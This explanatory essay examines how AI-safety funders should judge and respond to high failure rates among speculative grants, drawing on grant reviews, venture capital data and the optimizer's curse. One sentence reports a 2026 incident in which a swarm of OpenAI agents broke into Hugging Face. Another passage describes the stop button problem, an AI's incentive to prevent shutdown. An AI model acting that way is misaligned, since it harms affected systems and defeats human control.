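# How research funders should respond when most speculative grants fail

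## Speculative research grants and what counts as a hit

A speculative grant funds research that will probably produce no major result but would be very valuable if it succeeded. Several philanthropic funders of AI safety, the field that tries to keep advanced AI systems from causing serious harm, make such grants. If most of a funder's speculative grants fail, the number of failures alone does not show whether its strategy was sound or it chose badly. The funder has four main options: keep its criteria, choose fewer grants with more care, start small and stop weak projects early, or spread the money more widely.

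One example is the Long-Term Future Fund, a project of the Centre for Effective Altruism that collected donations and made small grants, many of them to individuals. The Centre is a charity in a movement for doing as much good as possible with limited money. Nuño Sempere's *2018-2019 Long-Term Future Fund Grantees* (2021) followed up the grants from two of the fund's rounds, November 2018 and April 2019. The fund's own record of the larger round, *April 2019* (2019), lists $875,150 for 21 grantees.

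Sempere worked mostly alone and from public information. He searched briefly for each grantee on Google and two web forums popular in the field, at least two years after the grants were paid. He left out five grants worth $195,000 because of a perceived conflict of interest and sorted the other 23 as follows.

| Outcome | Grants | Funding |
|---|---|---|
| Beat expectations | 6 (26%) | $178,500 (22%) |
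| Met expectations | 5 (22%) | $147,250 (18%) |
| Fell short of hopes | 3 (13%) | $80,000 (10%) |
| Failed | 3 (13%) | $110,000 (13%) |
| Too little known to judge | 6 (26%) | $287,900 (36%) |
| All grants reviewed | 23 | $803,650 |

People have drawn different conclusions from this table about how well the fund chose its grants. Sempere wrote that part of him found a success rate of 30 to 40% disappointing, though he added that it might be about right for a fund that takes risks on purpose. One reader thought the results were good enough to suggest that the fund was not taking enough risk. Another pointed out that about as many grants beat expectations as fell short, and concluded that the fund had judged its grantees' chances fairly well.

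Some of the disagreement comes from how the hit rate is calculated. Six of the 23 grants did better than expected, a rate of 26%. Counting the five that did as well as expected raises the rate to 48%, and also excluding the six with unknown outcomes raises it to 65%. Those last six received the largest share of the money, and their lack of visible results is weak evidence of failure. When Sempere followed up on some of the grantees, he found that a few had produced work that was unpublished or hard to find.

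### Hits, hit rates and expected value

A hit is a grant whose result is valuable enough to justify many failed ones, and the hit rate is the share of grants in a portfolio that are hits. Sempere's table does not measure the hit rate, because he judged each grant against its own purpose. A small project that went well could therefore score higher than an important one that fell short of its plan.

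A funder can produce more value than another even if fewer of its grants succeed. Suppose, as an invented example, that a funder makes 20 grants of $50,000, totaling $1 million. Fourteen produce nothing, five produce work worth $100,000 each, and one produces work worth $9.5 million. The funder has one hit, a hit rate of 5%, but its grants produce $10 million of value. A more cautious funder also makes 20 grants of $50,000, and 18 of them produce work worth $100,000 each. Nine in ten of its grants succeed, but they produce only $1.8 million of value. These figures are simplified, since nobody can price research this exactly and a failed project may still teach something.

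Before the results are in, the first funder can judge its grants only by probabilities. A grant's expected value is the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability. If each grant had a 5% chance of producing $9.5 million, a 25% chance of producing $100,000 and a 70% chance of producing nothing, its expected value would be $475,000 plus $25,000, or $500,000. That is ten times the grant's cost, even though the project would probably fail.

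Hits-based giving means accepting many failures in return for a few very large successes. In *Our grantmaking process*, the AI Risk Mitigation Fund, a smaller AI safety funder, gives the example of a niche policy proposal, which governments may completely ignore or which may change what they do.

The policy makes sense when value follows a heavy-tailed distribution, where a few cases account for most of the total. In the example, one grant produced 95% of the value, and without it the funder would have spent $1 million to get $500,000 of value. Human height isn't heavy-tailed, so removing the tallest person from a group of 20 hardly changes the average. A heavy tail makes small portfolios hard to judge. How much a run of failures should change a funder's mind depends on the hit rate the funder expected at the start.

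The Long-Term Future Fund closed in August 2026, after making more than 820 grants worth just under $35 million in total. Its successor, the Transformative AI Fund, has told donors to expect that most of its grants will return little or nothing, and that an occasional very large success will have to make up for the rest (*EA Funds is launching the Transformative AI Fund*, 2026).

### How the definition changes the answer

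The loosest standard for success is that a grant met its own aims. By Sempere's figures, 11 of the 23 grants did at least that. Only six beat expectations, and that count depends on how much the funder expected, since a more pessimistic funder would see more grants exceed its expectations.

Under a stricter standard, a grant is a hit only if it changed its field. The table doesn't show which grants, if any, did. One of the 23 could account for nearly all the value, and it might not be among the six in the top row.

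The fund gave Robert Miles $39,000 to make videos about AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend. The nine videos he made in the two years after the grant averaged 107,000 views, compared with about 20,000 for his earlier ones. Sempere rated the grant more successful than expected, but wrote that its value probably depended on whether the videos produced researchers, donors or some wider change in society, which he could not measure. Miles also had other income, including about $12,000 a year from supporters on Patreon, so the fund could not claim all the credit for the videos.

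Whether a grant counts as a hit also depends on when it is assessed. Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) is the largest philanthropic funder of AI safety. Its *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) describes the funder's 2019 grant of $250,000 to a student side project that became MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers. The first cohort had five fellows and no permanent full-time staff. MATS now runs several cohorts a year, each with around 100 scholars, and it reports that over 80% of its alumni work full-time in AI safety and security. A reviewer who looked only at the first cohort would have had little reason to call the grant a hit.

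MATS also appears on another funder's list of successes. In *Reflections on my time on the Long-Term Future Fund*, Asya Bergal, who became the fund's chair in 2021, named seven public grantees that stood out to her, including Miles and MATS, which she listed under an earlier name. If each funder counts MATS in full, their combined total counts it twice. Bergal's list also can't be turned into a hit rate, because she offered the names as examples and gave no standard that the other grants had failed to meet.

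A funder that defines a hit after seeing the results can report a wide range of hit rates from the same portfolio. To learn anything from the hit rate, the funder has to decide in advance what will count as a hit and on what date it will judge the grants.

### From application to renewal

In *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* (2026), Luke Muehlhauser, who leads Coefficient's AI governance grantmaking, describes where its grants come from. Some begin as outside proposals and some are renewals for past grantees. Others go to new organisations that Coefficient helps create by identifying a gap and recruiting a founder to fill it.

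Funders that take open applications reject most of them. Bergal reports that the Long-Term Future Fund made 34 grants from 211 applications in 2020, and 263 from 878 in the year to March 2023. Some of the rejected projects may have been missed hits, meaning projects that would have been hits if the funder had not rejected or discontinued them. A hit rate leaves out rejected projects because it covers only the grants that the funder made.

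An investigator then examines the proposals that look promising. In Coefficient Giving's *Day in the Life* (2026), the biosecurity grantmaker Chris Bakerlee describes assessing a proposed fellowship on AI and biosecurity. He tested the applicants' assumptions, asked colleagues about their track record, thought through possible harms and suggested changes to the programme. The assessment took a little under two months. His colleague Trevor Levin describes two further steps: agreeing with a grantee on what would count as success and writing up the reasoning for the people who decide.

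Funders can decide on grants quickly. Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) reports that a typical Coefficient grant now needs active sign-off from one person besides the main investigator, and that one initial grant of $10 million went through 12 days after the first conversation.

A grantee may ask for more money when its grant runs out, but Muehlhauser gives reasons to be cautious about treating renewal as a sign of success. Coefficient may think well of a group and still keep it waiting because no one on the staff has time to investigate. It may also decide that the group would use more money well, but not as well as other grantees would.

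A funder that is unhappy with its results can change five things about this process.

The first is the funding bar, the lowest expected return per dollar at which a funder will make a grant. *Coefficient Giving just gave GiveWell $1 billion* (2026) reports that two funders lowered their bars for global health work in 2026. GiveWell, which recommends health charities, went from 8 times its benchmark to 6, and Coefficient went from 2,000 times its own benchmark to 1,000. A lower bar lets in projects the funder would previously have turned down. In *The Grant Decision Boundary*, the Long-Term Future Fund told donors that extra money would pay for projects similar in quality to, or slightly worse than, the ones it had only just accepted or rejected.

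Funders also choose how large a grant to make. The Transformative AI Fund expects to give less than $150,000 in most cases, while Coefficient recently approved $160 million for a single new research organisation, Resolution. A funder can also decide in advance what result would end the funding. These stopping rules save money on weak projects but risk creating missed hits. For example, a rule that required a large first cohort would have ended funding for MATS, which started with five fellows.

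Funders differ in who decides which grants to make. In 2019 the Long-Term Future Fund's managers voted independently and then reached a consensus through discussion. By 2023 a single manager evaluated most applications, and Bergal then reviewed them. Other funders, including Manifund, give budgets to regrantors, who make grants on their own judgement. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) describes a similar arrangement at the Survival and Flourishing Fund, where around 40 people each hold roughly $400,000 to $500,000 for fast grants.

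The choice of grantmakers may matter more than the procedure they follow. Caleb Parikh, the Long-Term Future Fund's last head, wrote in *Closing the LTFF* (2026) that the managers closed the fund rather than hand its name to a new team mainly because its track record mostly reflected the judgement of particular people. If he is right, Sempere's results are evidence about the managers of 2018 and 2019, but not much evidence about later ones.

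The last thing a funder can change is its mix of areas. *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* estimates that the Survival and Flourishing Fund gave 86% of its $34 million in 2025 to AI and 7% to biosecurity. Projects succeed more often in some areas than in others, so a funder can change its hit rate by moving money between areas, without getting better or worse at choosing projects.

### AI safety funding in 2025 and 2026

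The grants Sempere reviewed were a small part of a small field. *An overview of the AI safety funding situation* collects earlier estimates that put AI safety spending at about $9 million in 2017 and $40 million in 2019. The field has since grown a great deal. The figures below come from Manifund's digest, updated on 1 November 2026. Many are estimates, and some money may be counted twice because funders give to one another.

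| Funder | Given in 2025 | Grants in 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $409 million | 232 | $1 billion |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | not given | $200 million |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35 million | 88 | $64 million |
| Macroscopic | $30 million | not given | $100 million |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | about $15 million | not given | $40 million |
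| Schmidt Sciences | $10 million | 27 | $20 million |
| Manifund | $6 million | 144 | $8 million |
| Long-Term Future Fund (now Transformative AI Fund) | $1.2 million | 20 | $4 million |
| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | 0 | $250 million |

Coefficient accounts for roughly 70% of the 2025 total in this table, so its view of what counts as a hit matters a lot. Grant sizes also vary widely. BlueDot Impact, a training organisation that began making grants at scale in 2026, had given $9.15 million in 1,276 grants by November, an average of about $7,000. A hit rate based on the number of grants would count one of those the same as the $160 million for Resolution.

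Outsiders cannot be sure how many grants a funder has made. Coefficient's public list for its main AI fund shows 189 grants for 2025, yet Coefficient says its technical safety team alone made more than 200. The Long-Term Future Fund stopped requiring its grantees to accept public reporting, which Bergal believes brought in better applications. Funders can often see results that outsiders cannot, and Muehlhauser counts this private information among Coefficient's advantages. But because the information is private, few people can check a funder's account of its own record.

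Even with full access, success in AI safety would be hard to observe. Much of the work aims to prevent a catastrophe, and if none happens, it is difficult to say which grant, if any, helped. Some of the value appears only when a need arises, so earlier reviews of a grant can't count it. In July 2026, a swarm of OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models, and OpenAI brought in Redwood Research, a laboratory that Coefficient had helped to start years before. Ben Smith's *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* (2026) names Redwood as one of the two key groups involved.

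People in the field also disagree about which results are good. Coefficient made a grant to OpenAI, which later became one of the leading AI companies. A reader who replied to Muehlhauser's post wrote that the grant looks "fairly terrible" with hindsight. Its success depends on whether OpenAI has made AI safer or more dangerous, and people disagree about that.

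## The case for keeping the criteria: a few hits pay for the rest

A funder can keep its criteria for choosing grants even when most of them fail. It learns little when a grant it already expected to fail does so. The case for keeping the criteria depends on whether the estimates behind the grants were reasonable and whether the few successes are large enough to cover the cost of the rest.

Coefficient Giving has argued for this view since 2016, when it published an essay under its old name, Open Philanthropy. The essay's current version is *Hits-Based Giving*.

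### Coefficient Giving's argument

The argument starts from expected value. Coefficient considers a $1 million grant that is certain to prevent 500 premature deaths exactly as promising as one with a 10% chance of preventing 5,000 and a 90% chance of achieving nothing. In 2016 Open Philanthropy wrote that it was open to funding work "more than 90% likely to fail" if the expected value was high enough.

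So far this gives no reason to prefer risky grants to safe ones. Coefficient offers four reasons to think the risky ones are often better.

The first argument for keeping the criteria is that some past grants produced successes large enough to justify a great many failures. The Rockefeller Foundation paid for agricultural research that led to the Green Revolution, which Coefficient says is credited with saving roughly a billion people from starvation. Katharine McCormick funded research on the contraceptive pill when most of the medical establishment avoided it. The March of Dimes, a charity, backed Jonas Salk's work on a polio vaccine although many scientists were sceptical.

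Philanthropists also have more freedom than other funders. Governments answer to voters and companies to shareholders, but a philanthropist can wait decades for a result or support an unpopular idea. The third reason is the example of venture capital, where investors accept many losses for a few enormous gains. The last reason is that somebody has probably already funded the projects with strong evidence, expert support and obvious appeal, so neglected opportunities tend to look odd or uncertain.

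For this reason, Open Philanthropy rejected any rule that would systematically discourage the biggest successes imaginable, so it didn't insist on strong evidence, a high chance of success or expert agreement. A funder might be tempted to add these requirements after a run of failures.

Coefficient Giving has other requirements. It looks for important problems that other funders neglect and that money can help solve, and for people with good track records. It doesn't fund a project if it isn't sure what success would look like. It also considers the worst plausible outcome, because an ambitious project can do harm as well as fail.

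Coefficient suspects that its own estimates are more often too optimistic than too pessimistic, and says this can be a practical reason to favour a safer grant even when a riskier one looks better in theory. The problem is worst for long shots, because few people can reliably tell a 5% chance of success from a 10% chance. If the risky grant in the example really has a 5% chance, it prevents 250 deaths on average, half as many as the safe one. Picking the highest-rated proposals adds to the error, since some of them rank highly only because the funder overrated them.

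### The examples and their limits

Coefficient names three hits of its own. It began funding David Baker's protein design laboratory at the University of Washington in 2017. The laboratory built widely used AI tools, and Baker won a Nobel Prize in 2024. Coefficient was also the first major funder of the "Yes In My Backyard" movement, whose campaigns for more housing have since won reforms in California and New York City. It also supported animal welfare groups that got cage-free commitments from more than 2,700 companies.

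It also lists disappointments. Its grants for gene drives, a genetic technique for fighting malaria, have advanced the science but have not yet saved lives. After COVID-19, it paid for advocacy on pandemic preparedness, but most of the proposed government funding never came through.

None of the three hits is in AI safety, and Coefficient doesn't say how many other bets it made to get them. The historical examples have the same gap, because people remember the funders who succeeded and forget the others (survivorship bias). Open Philanthropy acknowledged this in a footnote, but replied that the examples did not come from a huge pool, because each philanthropist would probably have been on a fairly short list of prominent people interested in the issue. That is a fair point about the number of funders, but it doesn't show how many failed projects each of them paid for.

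Wildeford (2016) tried to fill the gap in *How many hits does hits-based giving get?* by offering $1,500 for an answer. One of his suggestions was to compare the value of the greatest hits of the ten biggest foundations of 1975 to 2000 with their total spending. He gave up on the project in 2017 because most foundations had no public digital records of their grants, and the records that existed typically began after 2000.

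Wildeford worried that a hits-based funder with poor judgement would end up giving at random. Such a funder would get roughly the average return of the projects on offer, which could be worse than the return from a charity with strong evidence behind it. The case for keeping the criteria therefore depends on the funder finding enough of the field's enormous successes.

### What venture capital returns show

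Venture capital funds buy shares in young companies. They know what they paid and what they eventually got back, so the analogy with venture capital can draw on figures that philanthropy lacks.

About 6% of venture capital investments produce about 60% of returns, according to an often-cited figure. Dixon (2015) published it in *Performance Data and the 'Babe Ruth' Effect in Venture Capital*, using aggregated data from Horsley Bridge, which invests in venture capital funds. Evans's *In praise of failure* gives more detail on the same data, which cover just over 7,000 investments.

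Kerr, Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf (2014), in *Entrepreneurship as Experimentation*, calculated similar figures from a commercial database of US startups. They had to estimate some returns. For example, they assumed that investors got back 1.5 times their money when a company was sold for an undisclosed price. They report that other plausible assumptions gave similar results. They also cite Sahlman's figures from eleven early-stage venture firms. Levine (2014), in *Venture Outcomes are Even More Skewed Than You Think*, reported a fourth set, from the investment firm Correlation Ventures.

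| Data | Lost money | Large successes | Share of returns from large successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| US startups first funded 1985–2009 (Kerr and colleagues) | 55% | 6% returned over 5 times | about 50% |
| Eleven early-stage firms (Sahlman) | 64% | 8% returned over 5 times | about 60% |
| Horsley Bridge, 7,000 investments, 1985–2014 (Evans) | about half | 6% returned at least 10 times | 60% |
| Correlation Ventures, 21,000 financings (Levine) | 65% | 4% returned at least 10 times | not given |

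In all four datasets, about half or more of the investments lost money, and in the first three, a small group earned at least half of the returns. Dixon also found that the best funds lost money on a larger share of their investments than good funds did, but made up for it with bigger successes. Among investments that returned more than ten times their cost, the average return was almost 70 times for the best funds and around 20 times for good ones. But the worst funds also lost money often, so a high failure rate can come from either excellent or terrible judgement.

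A few big successes don't guarantee a good average either. Levine calculated that a $100 million fund that invested in 20 companies and had average luck would get back about $206 million before fees, a return of roughly 10% a year. Almost half of that money would come from big winners, but the fund would have only 0.8 of one on average. A fund with none would not return its investors' money after fees.

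Venture capital's actual returns have been mixed. *US Private Equity & Venture Capital Benchmark Commentary* (Sample, Carneal and Slotsky, 2026) reports that US venture capital earned 8.1% a year after fees over the 25 years to the end of 2025. The same money put into the technology-heavy Nasdaq index at the same times would have earned 11.7%. Venture capital also trailed the Nasdaq over 10, 15 and 20 years, though it beat the broader S&P 500 index over 15 and 20.

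A philanthropic funder must similarly compare speculative grants with proven charities, but it has less information than an investor. Investors eventually find out how much each company returned, while a funder may never learn what a grant was worth. A grant can also do harm, whereas an investor can lose no more than the money invested.

### When only the best project counts

A simple model shows how a funder might get value from many grants when only one of them matters. Suppose all the projects in an area address the same problem, and people will use only the best solution. Each project's value is an independent random draw from an exponential distribution, in which small values are common and larger ones steadily rarer. About 63% of projects are worth less than the average.

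With *n* grants, the expected value of the best project is:

average value × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + ... + 1/*n*)

Light bulbs illustrate the formula. If ten bulbs last a year on average, with exponentially distributed lifetimes, the first fails after an average of a tenth of a year. These bulbs don't wear out with age, so the other nine are still as good as new, and the next failure takes another ninth of a year on average. Once nine have failed, the last bulb lasts one more year on average. Adding up all the waits gives the average lifetime of the longest-lasting bulb, just as the formula gives the value of the best project.

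The best of 10 projects is worth about 2.9 times the average, and the best of 100 is worth about 5.2 times the average. The funder has spent ten times as much for less than twice the value, so at some point it should start funding another area. If three areas have average project values of 3, 2 and 1, a funder with 60 grants should make 30, 20 and 10 of them. A funder that valued every result, not only the best in each area, would put all 60 grants into the first area.

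These diminishing returns depend heavily on the shape of the distribution. *Venture Capital Portfolio Construction and the Main Factors Impacting the Optimal Strategy* (2023) describes venture returns with a power law, which has a much heavier tail. A pure power law allows unlimited returns, but the largest returns in the past two decades have been between 50 and 1,000 times the investment, so the second row below caps returns at 1,000 times.

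| Distribution | Best of 10, compared with the average | Best of 100, compared with the average |
|---|---|---|
| Exponential | 2.9 times | 5.2 times |
| Power law fitted to venture returns, capped | about 6.5 times | about 40 times |

With the heavier tail, ten times as many grants produce a best project worth about six times as much. If research projects vary as widely as startups, a funder has good reason to keep making grants in the same area. But both calculations assume that the hundredth project is as promising as the first. If a funder starts with its favourite proposals, later ones will be weaker.

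### One grant that paid for all the others?

Manifund has quantified the idea that one successful grant can make up for all the others, using the example of Timaeus, a group that studies how the internal workings of AI models develop during training. Timaeus began as a planned six-month project and received its first funding, $143,000 from four of Manifund's regrantors, in August 2023. The Survival and Flourishing Fund gave it $455,000 later that year. In June 2026 Timaeus announced that it was merging into Resolution, the research organisation to which Coefficient gave $160 million.

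Manifund's *When you donate can matter more than where* (2026) treats these grants like investments in a startup. About half of Resolution's founding team came from Timaeus, but Manifund gave Timaeus only 20% of the credit for the $160 million, or $32 million. Timaeus had raised $599,700 in 2023, so this was a 53-fold return, which would make the original $143,000 worth $7.6 million. Manifund's whole regranting budget up to then was $5.2 million, so it concluded that this single grant had more than paid back that budget.

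The arithmetic is correct, but the result depends on generous assumptions. Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* explains that $52 million of the grant depends on how well hiring goes and how much computing power the organisation needs. The 20% is also a guess. Coefficient Giving's announcement of the grant described Resolution as a new organisation led by Geoffrey Irving and didn't mention Timaeus.

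The startup comparison also leaves out dilution. When a startup issues new shares to raise more money, its early investors own a smaller fraction of the company. Manifund assumed that Timaeus sold the same fraction of its "impact equity" every year but did not reduce the early funders' share to match. Timaeus raised money again in 2024 and 2025, then received the Resolution grant in 2026. If each of those three rounds had sold 20% of the equity, the early funders would have kept only 51% of their original stake.

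| Change to the calculation | Return on 2023 grants | Value of Manifund's $143,000 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 53 times | $7.6 million |
| Count only the guaranteed $108 million | 36 times | $5.15 million |
| Give Timaeus 10% of the credit | 27 times | $3.8 million |
| Sell 20% of the equity in each later round | 27 times | $3.9 million |

Any one of these changes brings the value below the $5.2 million budget.

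A more serious problem is that the calculation counts another funder's spending as impact. The $160 million is what Resolution's research will cost, and nobody yet knows what the research will be worth. Manifund's figure would still be $7.6 million if Resolution never discovered anything useful. Startup valuations are also guesses about the future, but an early investor may be able to sell shares at that price, while Manifund can't sell its share of Timaeus.

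Coefficient's decision is still some evidence in Manifund's favour, because a well-informed funder looked at the people involved and made its largest ever AI safety grant. Jesse Hoogland, who founded Timaeus, said that Manifund's money let the group start months earlier. Since another funder gave three times as much that autumn, the earlier start may be most of what Manifund's grant achieved.

Manifund also chose this example after seeing how its grants had turned out. In a later fundraising post, Manifund (2026) wrote that "looking at a few successes can prove the value of our program." If a single grant had produced more value than the whole budget cost, and the other grants had done no harm, the programme would have been worth the money however Manifund found the example. But it wouldn't show that Manifund could do it again, because many funders were backing new projects in 2023 and one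 of them was likely to have backed whichever project later raised the most.

Other grants on Manifund's list have results that don't depend on later fundraising. In July 2023, Manifund gave Neuronpedia $2,500, the project's first funding. Neuronpedia now makes free tools for studying the inside of AI models, and Manifund reports that Google DeepMind and Anthropic use them. That use is better evidence of a hit than later fundraising, even without a dollar value.

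### Whether the strategy can be shown to be wrong

Critics of hits-based giving object that it can excuse any result, because a funder can call any success a hit and explain any failure by saying that it always expected most grants to fail. Even a funder with no judgement could defend its record this way for years.

Open Philanthropy saw this danger in 2016 and tried to distinguish a hits-based approach from arrogance. A funder that takes the approach seriously admits its doubts, works hard to understand the case against its ideas and behaves honestly towards others. Outsiders can observe some of this before results arrive and use it to judge whether a funder is careful, but a careful funder can still back the wrong projects.

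The best reply is to make predictions. Coefficient Giving asks its grant investigators to forecast the odds of success and tracks the forecasts. If investigators give 40 grants a 5% chance each of becoming a hit, they are predicting about two hits, and that prediction can be wrong. For the test to be fair, the funder has to record which grants are long shots when it makes them, along with the standard and date it will use to judge them. Otherwise it can later call an ordinary failure a long shot, or claim that it planned a lucky success.

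A hits-based strategy can also make a funder less interested in checking how its grants performed. Open Philanthropy at first expected to publish an in-depth review of each grant's performance, but later decided that its hits-based approach limited the benefits of focusing on grantees' accountability. That is partly reasonable, because a funder can learn little from detailed spending reports about whether a long shot was worth trying. But a funder can ask less of its grantees and still record its own predictions and pay an outsider to grade them.

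A funder could also use those records to tell when to keep its criteria. If it predicted two hits from 40 grants and got two, the 38 failures give it no reason to change them. If it got none, it would need to work out how likely that was to happen by chance.

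## The case for fewer, more carefully chosen grants

A funder that gets fewer hits than it predicted may have chosen badly. It may have passed over good proposals, in which case it should investigate more before it pays. Or it may have received few good proposals, in which case closer reading would not have helped, and it would have to find better projects elsewhere or design them itself. Either change takes staff time, so a funder that makes one will usually make fewer grants.

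### A disputed grant for a video game

In July 2022 the Long-Term Future Fund approved $100,000 for Lone Pine Games to develop and market a video game about the stop button problem. The problem is that an AI system has a reason to stop people switching it off, because it can't reach its goal once it is off. Almost two years later, a critic looked for the game and found no mention of it outside the fund's website. The company had released one earlier game, a city-building simulator, and had since abandoned it. The critic added that Robert Miles had explained the problem clearly in two videos in 2017, and that $100,000 could have paid for cataract surgery for around 4,000 people.

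The fund manager who had evaluated the grant replied that most early-stage ventures like this one produce nothing. The fund had approved it when donations were so plentiful that good projects were hard to find, and the manager probably wouldn't make the grant again. A colleague believed that the grantee had worked the promised hours, but said that such speculative advocacy grants had rarely succeeded.

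The reply is only partly convincing. Nobody could have known whether the game would reach the right people. An earlier game about a dangerous AI, Universal Paperclips, had more than 450,000 players in its first 11 days, and people in the field still disagree about whether it did AI safety any good. But as another reader pointed out, it should have been much easier to predict whether the game would get made. A funder can accept a low chance that finished work will change anything and still expect the grantee to finish it. A closer look at the developer's plan and budget might have helped the funder judge how likely that was.

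We can't judge the fund's overall choices from one bad grant, or Manifund's from its best one. The critic mentioned many other cases, some worse, but didn't list them. The fund's grants averaged about $40,000, compared with more than $5 million at GiveWell. If an investigation costs $5,000 in staff time, it adds an eighth to the cost of a $40,000 grant but only a thousandth to the cost of a $5 million one. Careful investigation is therefore easier to justify for a funder that makes a few large grants.

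### Why the best-looking grants disappoint

Even a funder whose estimates are right on average should expect the grants it picks to do worse than it estimated. Smith and Winkler showed in *The Optimizer's Curse* (2006) that the selection itself causes this shortfall. Every estimate contains some error, so a funder that picks the proposals with the highest estimates tends to pick ones it overrated and reject ones it underrated.

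Suppose three proposals are equally good, and the funder's estimates have a typical error (standard deviation) of one unit. The highest estimate will be 0.85 units too high on average. With 30 equally good proposals, the overestimate rises to about two units, according to a textbook passage quoted in Muehlhauser's *The Optimizer’s Curse and How to Beat It* (2011).

The disappointment shrinks when some proposals really are better than others, because the funder is then more likely to pick the best one because it is the best. The table shows this for three proposals with evenly spaced true values. Its figures come from *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (Smith and Winkler, 2007), which fixed a simulation error that had made the problem look smaller. The original paper gave an overestimate of only 0.22 for a gap of one unit.

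| Gap between one proposal and the next | Chance of picking the best | Average overestimate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33% | 0.85 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.54 |
| 2 | 92% | 0.21 |
| 3 | 98% | 0.07 |

Speculative research probably belongs near the top of this table, since the odds of long shots are hard to estimate. The curse also affects the test of a funder's predictions. If investigators forecast the odds for every proposal and the funder backs those with the highest forecasts, the funder will probably get fewer hits than the forecasts imply, even with average luck.

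Smith and Winkler's remedy is to combine each estimate with what the funder already knew about similar projects. The pseudonymous blogger titotal, in *The best cause will disappoint you*, explains their formula:

revised estimate = weight × estimate + (1 − weight) × group average

weight = 1 / (1 + (spread of errors / spread of true values)²)

Suppose a funder estimates that a project is worth 3 times its funding bar, while similar projects average 1 times the bar. If the funder's errors are as large as the real differences between projects, it should weight its estimate and the average equally and value the project at 2 times the bar. The next table shows how this value changes with the quality of the estimate.

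| Size of errors, compared with real differences | Weight on the estimate | An estimate of 3 becomes |
|---|---|---|
| Half as large | 0.8 | 2.6 |
| Equally large | 0.5 | 2.0 |
| Twice as large | 0.2 | 1.4 |

In this example the correction wouldn't change the number of grants, because any project with an estimate above 1 stays above 1 after the correction. The correction matters more when the typical proposal falls below the bar. If similar projects average 0.5 and the weight is 1/2, a proposal needs an estimate of 1.5 to reach the bar. If the weight is 0.2, it needs 3. A funder that took its estimates at face value would then have approved many grants it should have rejected.

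The correction can also change which projects a funder prefers. Titotal simulated a choice among 30 charities. Half were speculative, and their estimates had errors four times as large as the others', but they were no better on average. A speculative charity had the highest estimate 93% of the time, and choosing it was usually a mistake. Ignoring the speculative charities saved nearly twice as many lives as choosing the highest estimate. Applying the formula saved even more, and it picked a speculative charity only about 10% of the time.

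A hits-based funder would object to this simulation's assumption that the true value of speculative projects varies no more than that of ordinary ones. If their true values, like their errors, were four times as spread out, the formula would give both groups the same weight. Titotal acknowledges that the ratio between the two spreads is what matters, and that a heavy-tailed distribution of true values would weaken the curse. Funders see only their own estimates, which mix real differences with errors, so they have to guess the ratio. They can still make the discount explicit. GiveWell, for instance, multiplies its estimate for deworming programmes by 0.13, because most of the evidence for higher incomes comes from follow-ups to a single experiment.

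### Better prediction or more attempts

A funder with limited staff can look briefly at many proposals or closely at a few. Suppose it has about 100 days for investigation and enough money for one project. The proposals' true values follow a bell curve with an average of 1 and a standard deviation of 1. After one day, the funder's estimate of a proposal's value has a typical error of 2. Investigating for four times as long halves the error, as it would if each day brought an independent opinion.

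| Proposals investigated | Days on each | Typical error | Average true value of the project chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 2 | 2.1 |
| 25 | 4 | 1 | 2.4 |
| 6 | 16 | 0.5 | 2.1 |

Investigating 25 of 100 proposals for four days each works better than glancing at all of them. Spending 16 days on each of six is no better than glancing at all 100, because the funder never looks at the other 94. A sensible funder would look quickly at every proposal and then closely at the ones that seem best, which are also the most likely to be overrated.

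Drug companies face a similar choice. The cost of developing a new drug rose nearly 100-fold between 1950 and 2010, after inflation, even though chemists had learned to make and test compounds far faster. Scannell and Bosley (2016), in *When Quality Beats Quantity*, built a model to explain how both could be true. In their model, each candidate drug gets a score on a test, and the company develops only those that score above a threshold. The quality of the test is the correlation between its scores and how well the drugs work in people, where 0 is useless and 1 is perfect.

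In much of the range they examined, raising the correlation by 0.1, say from 0.4 to 0.5, increased the share of chosen drugs that succeeded more than screening ten times as many candidates did. When the correlation was very low, extra screening hardly helped, because the highest scores then come mostly from error and a larger pool just produces larger errors.

Extra rounds of testing did not make up for a poor test. In one comparison, a single test with a correlation of 0.9 found one good candidate for every 14 screened. Three tests in a row with correlations of 0.6 found one for every 70, and a smaller share of the candidates they approved were good. Adding a test could even make the choice worse if it mostly repeated an earlier one and had little connection with the final outcome. This suggests that a grant committee would learn less from a second reviewer with the same background and documents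 as the first than from someone who has worked with the applicant.

Scannell and Bosley also cite a 2014 review of AstraZeneca's drug pipeline by Cook and colleagues, who pointed out that managing research by quantity rather than by the quality of decisions had sometimes backfired. Scannell and Bosley suspect that companies do it anyway because quantity is easy to measure and report, while the quality of a test is at best an educated guess. Funders could make the same mistake, since they can count grants and dollars long before they know what the research achieved.

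Scannell and Bosley believe their results also apply to academic research and many other searches for something rare. Speculative grants resemble drug projects in that most fail and the failures account for much of the cost. But their argument comes from a mathematical model, and research funding differs from drug development in ways that weaken it.

Drug companies can check their tests against a common standard, whether a drug eventually wins approval, but they still can't measure the quality of those tests precisely. Funders of open-ended research have no such standard, so they would find it harder to tell whether a new selection method was an improvement. The model also counts every success equally, while a hits-based funder might get most of its value from one grant. A process that raised the hit rate but screened out that grant would leave the funder worse off. Applicants also learn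 what a funder likes and write their proposals accordingly, whereas a molecule doesn't change in response to a test.

### Recruiting founders

Better selection can't help much if no one applies with good projects. Coefficient Giving's AI teams have responded by putting more of their effort in 2026 into creating new organisations and recruiting founders. They want to see projects such as a credible scorecard of AI companies and more independent auditors of AI developers. Coefficient closed one of its open calls for proposals so that staff would have more time for this work.

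The teams' main reasons are that they expect powerful AI sooner than they used to and that open calls had left important gaps without good applicants. They also think the results justify the effort. Coefficient Giving reports that many of its best grants were far above its funding bar, but that it had to recruit a founder or effectively incubate an organisation before there was anything to fund.

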